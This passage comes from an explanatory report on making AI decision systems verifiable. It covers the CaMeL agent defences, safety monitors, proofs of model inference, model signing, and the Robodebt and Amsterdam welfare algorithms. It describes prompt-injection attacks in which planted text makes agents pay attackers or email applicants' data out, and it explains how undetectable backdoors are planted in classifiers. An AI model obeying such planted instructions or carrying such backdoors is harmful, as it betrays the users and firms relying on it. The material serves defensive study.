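For comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents without CaMeL completed 75% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4.1 and 89% with GPT-5.5. The figures can't simply be subtracted from one another, because the models and software differ. The reruns by Garby and colleagues also used only 16 banking tasks, so their margins of error are about 25 percentage points either way. But those reruns changed only the policy checks, and completion fell by almost half with both models,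 so the strict policies clearly prevented agents from completing many tasks.

Separating the planner from the reader can itself reduce task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step industrial tasks, with five models and no policies set. It reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, whereas CaMeL can only follow paths already in the program. In some cases, a program requested data for one period, received data for another and continued. An invoice program could make the same mistake if the order search returned last month's order for the same amount.

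For some tasks there is no safe program to write. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to tasks in which the untrusted material specifies what to do next. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, the planner solved this by writing a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools the agent used. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could make the agent do almost anything.

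In return, the firm gets strong resistance to attack. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* comparison. In the completed banking runs, Garby and colleagues recorded 5 successful attacks out of 622 with the policy checks off and none with them on. These were fixed attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found misleading, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The design is better evidence because it leaves the attacker no way to add a step to the program.

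The separation protects a payment agent less than those scores suggest. Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and found that in 97 of them the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a task that only summarises transactions. The invoice agent's program always contains a payment, so most frauds against it would be like the other 47 pairs, where safety depends on the policy.

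### Attacks that remain, and designs that address them

CaMeL relies on the user's request being honest. Tallam and Miller note that a fraudster could persuade an employee to paste harmful text into the request, which the planner would treat as a genuine instruction. The agent's summary for the clerk can repeat a hidden sentence, such as a request to forward a file, and the clerk may act on it. A program can also reveal secrets through how long it runs or how many times it repeats a step.

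Firms often build systems in which one agent passes work to others, and protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agents that fetched and summarised the data correctly treated it as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

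Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner has no access to the data. In a test with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the new rule reduced completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not establish general robustness, since stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed.

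Garby and colleagues found a subtler problem in CaMeL's tracking. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But a program can also leak information by leaving a variable alone. For example, a program might change a flag only when a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag stays unchanged and unmarked, and a later step that sends an email whenever the flag is unchanged can reveal the high balance. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail. Each refusal by the policy can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about a secret, and enough reruns can reveal the whole secret.

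Garby and colleagues responded by building a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proving that its tracking has no such gaps. A computer checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that runs the agent. The proof does not rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish. Some tasks need the planner to mark an untrusted value as trusted, and the language allows this only in an explicit step that an auditor can find. Their agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

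Both successful attacks came from the same case. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent did what the user wanted with the information it had. According to Garby and colleagues, three other systems, including CaMeL, have the same weakness, which suggests that it is a general limit of information-flow tracking. For the invoice firm, the equivalent attack is a convincing false invoice. Tracking can show that the amount came from the supplier's email, but the firm needs the purchase order to confirm that it owes the money.

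Other successors check the program before it runs. CaMeL applies its policy to one tool call at a time, so it may detect a problem only after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a map of all the paths it could take. They then test rules about whole paths with a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively. The invoice firm could require that no path reach a payment before a successful match with a purchase order. It could also require that every invoice the agent opens is eventually either paid or sent to a clerk, which a check on single tool calls can't express. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the planner so it can fix the program. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

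*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It replaces CaMeL's policies with redundant checks and restrictions on how the agent may consult the reader. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that persist between requests, where poisoned memory becomes a danger. Its reader has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must answer in a fixed format.

### Monitors that can take over a car

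When a policy blocks a payment, the money stays where it is, but a car at 72 km/h has no equally safe way to do nothing. Engineers who put limits on machines therefore pair the complex controller, which may contain neural networks, with a much simpler one that they can verify thoroughly. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, a monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in an unsafe state. Engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe, as long as the monitor switches in time.

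The monitor needs to know the last moment at which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For a car following another, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, gives a formula for the minimum gap. It assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

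minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes t seconds to respond, accelerates at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than c.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². While responding, the car behind covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. The monitor repeats this calculation many times a second. If the gap falls to the minimum, the simple controller brakes, regardless of the neural networks' output.

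The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car behind could also brake at 8 m/s², a gap of about 14 m would be enough. If a wet road limited that car to 3 m/s², it would need about 62 m, and a monitor still set for 4 m/s² would let it drive 19 m too close. If a developer always assumes the worst road surface, the car will leave long gaps, which other drivers will fill. Each time one does, the car has to slow down again.

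RSS sets out how a car must drive so as not to cause a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind.

The formula also needs a measured gap. If the car's object detector misses a lorry, the monitor has nothing to measure and lets the car drive on. The simple monitor therefore depends on the complex detector. A second sensor of a different type helps, because radar may detect a lorry that a camera misses. However, fog, rain or an unusual object can still affect both.

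Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe a monitor for a car that parks itself. The car's emergency brake acts only when a neural network detects an obstacle. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance worked backwards from hazards, such as failing to see a pedestrian, to measurable conditions that make them more likely, including fog, poor light and speed. While the car is driving, the monitor combines these measurements with evidence about the network and its training data to estimate how likely the network is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

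Setting the limits for such a monitor is difficult. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used a learning program to derive limits from simulated drives, and two of the rules they print contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun conditions, every speed above 43.79 km/h is unsafe under one rule, but speeds above 56.64 km/h are safe under the other unless the rain is heavy. An engineer would presumably correct this before anyone used the rules in a car, but it shows that developers have to check a monitor as carefully as the system it watches.

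### Proving what a neural network will do

A developer can sometimes use formal verification to show that the model itself stays within a limit. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

The three-input credit model from earlier is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the lender wants to guarantee that it never refuses an applicant who has missed no payments and whose debts are at most 20% of income. The formula is z = −3 + 0.8m + 4d − 0.1y. Within that range, the worst case is m = 0, d = 0.2 and y = 0, which gives z = −2.2 and a 10% chance of default. This is below the 20% cut-off, so the guarantee holds for every such applicant. The same check would have exposed the backwards weight of +0.1. With that weight, an applicant with no missed payments, debts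 at 20% of income and ten years at one address scores 23%, and the lender refuses her.

Neural networks are harder to check because they aren't linear. In a common type, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given combination of units that output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula like the credit model's. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Verification programs first calculate limits on each unit's output over the whole input range, which rules out most combinations at once, and then split the rest into smaller cases.

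The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017, researchers at Stanford published Reluplex, a verification program that proved several properties of these networks. One was that, when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice. Such a proof covers only a single piece of advice, so to show that the aircraft will stay apart, engineers also need a model of how they fly and how quickly they respond.

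Researchers have since verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually for a much narrower property, that no small change to a particular image alters the label the classifier gives it. Each proof covers only one image, so every other image needs its own. Language models are much larger, with billions of weights.

Besides the problem of size, a developer has to be able to state the property to be proved. The ACAS Xu properties can be written down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula that picks out every camera image containing a pedestrian or every fraudulent invoice. Developers therefore have good reason to put the guarantee in the parts of a system that handle measured or recorded quantities, such as the braking rule or the payment policy, and to treat the neural network as a component that may fail.

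### The policy and its assumptions

All these guarantees cover only the written policy, and only while its assumptions are true. The parking car's safety requirement is that it must not collide with a pedestrian "unless its velocity is zero". That is sensible in a car park, but a car that stopped on a motorway would also comply. The invoice agent can pay a supplier twice without breaking a rule that it only pays registered suppliers.

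The policy can also be wrong or incomplete. Tallam and Miller point out that a large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function, and that these functions tend to become inconsistent as different teams write them. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that can use a language model to turn a written request into formal rules. Software then rejects any rule that refers to a nonexistent tool. A rule can pass that check and still not be what the firm meant, so someone who understands the firm's payments has to read it.

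The proof by Garby and colleagues rests on the assumption that developers label every data source correctly. If a developer marks the supplier register as trusted and a fraudster then gets a false account into it, the interpreter will approve payments to that account. For a car, the assumptions include the condition of the brakes and tyres, which changes with use.

Verifying the credit model also assumes that the lender is running the weights it verified. If an intruder or a careless developer replaces the weights file, the lender's decisions will come from weights the proof doesn't cover.

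## How can one prove that the approved model is making the decisions?

Suppose the lender refused an applicant in March because her estimated chance of default was 31%, and in October an auditor asks for proof that the approved model made that decision. The auditor can work backwards from the decision through a series of questions, each of which needs its own evidence. He first asks whether 31% is the score the lender recorded in March, and for which application. Then he asks which software and weights produced the score, and what data the weights came from.

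### The recorded score

Most of that evidence relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, such as the 256-bit number produced by the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one digit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. To detect a change, the auditor needs the original hash from a trusted source. A digital signature can supply this. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash.

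If the lender hashes each record separately, an intruder who edits a score can replace its hash too. A tamper-evident log prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one. A toy hash function shows the effect: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new score, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. With scores of 31, 12 and 8, and a starting value of 0, the log runs:

| Record | Original score | Hash | Score after the edit | Hash |
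|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 × 31 + 12 = 229, remainder 27 | 12 | 7 × 17 + 12 = 131, remainder 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 × 27 + 8 = 197, remainder 96 | 8 | 7 × 30 + 8 = 218, remainder 16 |

The intruder changed only the first score, but every later hash is different. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute all of them, so the lender must regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the firm. An auditor who received 96 in March will notice that the log now ends in 16. An intruder can still edit, undetected, any records added since the lender last sent out a hash.

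Checking a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute every hash after the disputed record. A Merkle tree is faster. The lender hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that the third record is included, the lender hands over that record, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the other two values, and compares it with the root he already holds. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million records contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The applicant could run the same check without seeing anyone else's record.

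A log can't show that the software recorded what it did. If the lender records a false score or fails to log a decision, the chain will show no sign of it. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) makes this point about agents and recommends recording the permissions in force, the version of the policy that allowed each action, and the source of every input that mattered. The lender's record similarly needs the full application, the hash of the model, the score and the cut-off. If a credit agency signs the payment history it supplies, the auditor can also check that the lender didn't alter it, but still has to trust that the agency got the history right.

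### The software that was running

With a complete record and a copy of the approved model, the auditor can rerun the calculation. For a model as small as the lender's, this takes little computation and is usually sufficient. The rerun shows the approved model's score for that application. If it is 31%, the applicant lost nothing, even if another program produced the original score.

Rerunning the model is harder for a firm that rents a language model over the internet, like the one with the invoice agent. The firm doesn't have the weights, and even the supplier may get a different answer the second time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results depend on the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which changes with the number of requests it processes together. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a supplier could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller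 model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely or cutting the model's reasoning short. A signed receipt wouldn't rule these out, because the supplier would be vouching for itself.

Attestation provides evidence from the hardware of which software is running. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When software starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If the approved software only loads a weights file with the correct hash, the attestation covers the weights too.

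This protection can now run with little loss of speed. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with standard software settings (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The loss depends less on the size of the model than on how the firm uses it. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports overhead on the H200 that is high for short inputs and small batches but shrinks as either grows. Splitting a model across several processors adds further overhead, because the traffic between them must be encrypted.

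The customer has to trust the manufacturer, its firmware and anyone who can physically reach the machine. Physical access became a greater concern in October 2025, when researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. The device cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attack also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's processors, which relies on the Intel or AMD chip beside them. Someone with a stolen attestation key can make unprotected software look protected.

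AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what the product is designed to resist. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel took the same position and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Attestation is still useful against remote intruders and malicious software. It is much weaker when the suspect owns the computer, so a lender that runs its own servers can't use it alone to convince an auditor who suspects the lender.

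### Mathematical proof of a single output

A zero-knowledge proof works regardless of who owns the hardware. It shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, in this case the model's weights. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each decision, it then proves that running the model with the committed weights on the application gives the reported score.

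*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. A program rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a prime. A neural network mostly computes long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short polynomial that must fit its earlier answers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A prover who starts from a false total will almost certainly fail to answer consistently. For steps that aren't sums, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. Most systems replace the verifier's random numbers with a hash, so the lender can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can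 check it later.

Producing the proof is the expensive part, because it has to cover every intermediate number in the calculation. Reported costs vary enormously:

| System | Model (billions of weights) | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small (0.12) | 16 | 32 processor threads | 104 s | 6.5 |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large (0.77) | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 s | 33 |
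| zkLLM | 13 | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | 0.39 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32) | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.02 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401, of which each token uses 16) | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 | About 220 s | 0.009 |

The GPT-2 times come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the zkLLM time from the review by Xia and colleagues, and the last two rows from Solberg, who built Sable and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The FlashProve time is calculated from its reported rate of 111 tokens per second. Xia and colleagues warn that authors' figures aren't directly comparable, because hardware, rounding and security levels differ. The GPT-2 runs also look worse than they should, because they spread a large fixed overhead over 16 tokens. Even so, the choice of proof system has clearly mattered more than model size. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token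 reply from a 13-billion-weight model would take 18 days. It assumed a fresh proof for every token, whereas Sable proves a whole reply at once.

For a 4,096-token request, the Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices and takes 41–50 times as long as running the model. A firm could afford that for a €4,200 payment, but probably not for every email the agent reads. Sable proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

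Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and differs slightly from the original. On a standard test text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. For the two newer models that Solberg tested, its scores on two sets of exam questions and arithmetic problems stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. A firm that wants proofs therefore has to approve the whole-number version and use it to make the decisions.

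Song proposes to prove the original model as it runs, by checking a random sample of its calculations. If a fraction s of them is wrong, k random checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A supplier that swaps in a cheaper model gets nearly every calculation wrong, so a few checks expose it. But at Song's default settings, a supplier could corrupt just under half of the calculations and still pass, and the method isn't designed to catch small changes to the output. Sampling therefore works well for policing a supplier over many requests, but poorly for proving that one refusal was correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampling to a model with 70 billion weights, in a single run.

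Customers who accept weaker evidence can use faster checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the supplier puts the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals those along one path through the network. Each check therefore covers only a tiny part of the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

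A zero-knowledge proof requires trust in cryptographic assumptions and in the program that implements it. For FlashProve, a computer has checked the mathematical proof of the protocol, but its developers have only tested the program. Assumptions about how people use a certificate can also fail. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) constructs attacks on cryptographic certification of decision trees, a type of model that lenders often use.

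### The weights file

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs identify a model by its hash or commitment, but the auditor still needs to know which hash or commitment belongs to the model the lender approved. The approval committee can establish this by signing the model, and the lending software then loads only files with the committee's valid signature. This would have stopped the intruder who flipped the sign of the last weight, but it would not have caught the developer's mistyped +0.1, because the committee would have signed the model with the error already in it.

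A large model consists of many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard way to sign them together. NVIDIA, which uses it for its published models, describes the signed bundle as a list of all the files with their hashes, optional details such as the version, and one signature over everything. Firms can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as a work account, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. Whoever checks the model specifies which identity should have signed it.

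Sigstore also enters each signature in a public log, where a firm can look for signatures that someone else made in its name. Everyone depends on this central log, but in a post to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) argues that this dependence isn't a major problem because independent monitors watch the log.

Signing takes almost no computation, since the signer only has to hash each file once, but adoption is still at an early stage. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. By July, two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In May 2026, the latest release was still Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), from the previous October, which was labelled "alpha", meaning unfinished. In a draft outline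 of controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed to include checks on software integrity, provenance and component authenticity, but it did not plan to complete the series until 2027.

### The training data

In addition to a signature, which shows who vouches for a file, a file can have provenance, a record of how it was made. The best-known scheme for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), also from OpenSSF. The service that builds a program issues a signed statement identifying the source code it used and the file it produced. Higher levels of the scheme require stronger protection against tampering with the build. For a trained model, the statement would also have to list the training data and settings. The auditor still has to trust the build service, but no longer has to trust every developer who uses it.

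An inventory of components, often called a bill of materials, is simpler. It lists the models, data sets and software libraries in a product, which helps the lender find every system affected when one of them is faulty. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have sections for AI. An inventory proves nothing by itself, since its author may have left something out.

Data is the least developed part of this chain. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signatures for data sets and tamper-proof records about models as future goals. A hash can show that the training data hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the lender trained the model on it or that the data was free of poisoned records.

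In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of training can show that a model's weights came from particular data. *ZKBoost* (2026), from a team that includes JPMorgan researchers, presents the first such proof for XGBoost, a popular method for building decision trees. The paper lists credit risk as one use. The proof requires a live exchange between the lender and the auditor, so it convinces only the auditor who takes part.

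Proving how a model was trained takes much longer for large models. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and training takes many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that the finished model performs as well as its developer claims on inputs that an auditor chooses. This took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A good result on those inputs doesn't show which data the developer trained the model on.

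### Backdoors that no check can find

The model could contain a backdoor even if the log is intact, the hardware attests to the right software, the committee has signed the weights, and the supplier has proved that it trained them on the lender's own data.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision, and it could sell this service to applicants. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the bank may inspect.

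The first construction covers every kind of model, but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of many numerical fields, as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its decision. The bank could test applications for years without triggering a reversal, because nobody can produce a valid signature without the key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption shared by nearly all of modern cryptography. An engineer who examined the weights might still notice the added check.

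In the second result, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The network is a simple type with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Adding this pattern to an application reverses the decision. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. The newest encryption standards rely on closely related problems.

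A proof of correct training would therefore have to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Either approach works when the client knows exactly which training program it wants and only needs computing power, but a bank that hires a company for its expertise is in a harder position. Further training by the bank may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

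The second result is limited because large modern networks have many layers, and their developers train all of them. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction: someone without the key can find damaging changes at least as easily as the company can. Their own backdoor works in deep networks, and nobody could reliably detect it, even with unlimited computing power. It requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the other layers can stretch or shrink differences. It makes the network treat very different inputs as alike, rather than reversing a decision at will.

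*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to standard image classifiers. In one test, the trigger made a backdoored network label 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean network. The backdoored network's overall accuracy was 91%, down from 94% for the clean one, but a buyer who never sees the clean network cannot make that comparison.

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks. In the simplest case, the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The bank has the model score two random records that lie on a straight line with the application, instead of the application itself, and extends the line to estimate the application's score. If the model gives z = −1.6 for a record two steps away and −1.2 for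 one a single step away, the application should score −0.8, which is a refusal. If asked directly, the backdoored model might have returned −1.8, which would have approved the loan. The bank repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. The company can't have corrupted the model's answers for most random records, because the model would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test.

The guarantee doesn't require the bank to trust the model, but it does require the bank to know a lot about the task. The true answers must be close to linear (other versions of the method allow polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules), and the bank must know how applications are distributed. If credit risk were that close to linear, a lender with enough past borrowers could fit the linear model without the company. In the basic method, errors grow with the number of features. With 1,000 features,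 the model's scores on typical records must be 20,000 times as accurate as the answer the bank wants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

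## How can one show that the decision rule is sound and stays sound?

A signature or a cryptographic proof can show that the approved rule made a decision, but not that the rule was sound. The software in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but the rule was wrong, and from 2015 to 2019 the government used that rule to demand money it had no legal right to collect.

### Robodebt

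Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's bank regulator, APRA. Centrelink, which pays benefits, based each payment on the person's earnings that fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the software divided them evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, the software calculated an overpayment.

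Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims the full benefit. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

average income = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000

benefit due at that income = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = $250

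debt = 13 × (600 − 250) = $4,550

She owes nothing. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight while claiming, hid his wages, and neither worked nor claimed for the rest of the year. He was entitled to no benefit at that income, so he owes 13 × 600 = $7,800. Averaging gives him the same $4,550 debt as the honest woman, because an annual total doesn't show when the money came in.

The calculation is reliable only for people with steady incomes, which few claimants had. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, at the start of 2015–16. Some 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of the year.

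A small test would probably have exposed the fault. Centrelink could have collected payslips from a few hundred past claimants, calculated each debt from actual fortnightly earnings, and compared the results with the debts calculated from averages. Instead, it sent people a notice of the discrepancy and asked them to check or update their income details. If someone didn't reply with evidence, which might be five years old, Centrelink could use the average to calculate a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes how the government then recovered money by using debt collectors and taking people's tax refunds.

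The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop raising debts based on averages alone until November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia recorded the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

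The public inquiry that followed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). It found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and puts the number of victims above 500,000. The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not.

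Victims received compensation in two rounds, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. The court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) point out in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* that it covered some 648,000 people, almost a third of whom got no payment. The group was larger than the court's figure of 433,000, partly because it included people whose debts were based on income details they had supplied themselves. In 2024, claimants challenged the settlement, citing evidence that had only emerged at the Royal Commission.

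The government agreed to pay another A$475 million without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. That is an average of A$3,800 each, before any commission for the company that funded the case. The agreement also provides up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

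### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model much more carefully than Australia tested averaging, and still couldn't make it work. The model, Smart Check, picked out new welfare applications for investigation. In 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model the city hoped would let it investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up separate contributions from each feature of a case, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went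 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. The model couldn't refuse anyone a benefit, but a groundless investigation can itself be distressing.

The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could have learned the same bias from features that correlate with nationality.

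To test for such bias, the city compared the model's mistakes across groups. There are several ways to do this, and they gave conflicting answers about the original model:

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
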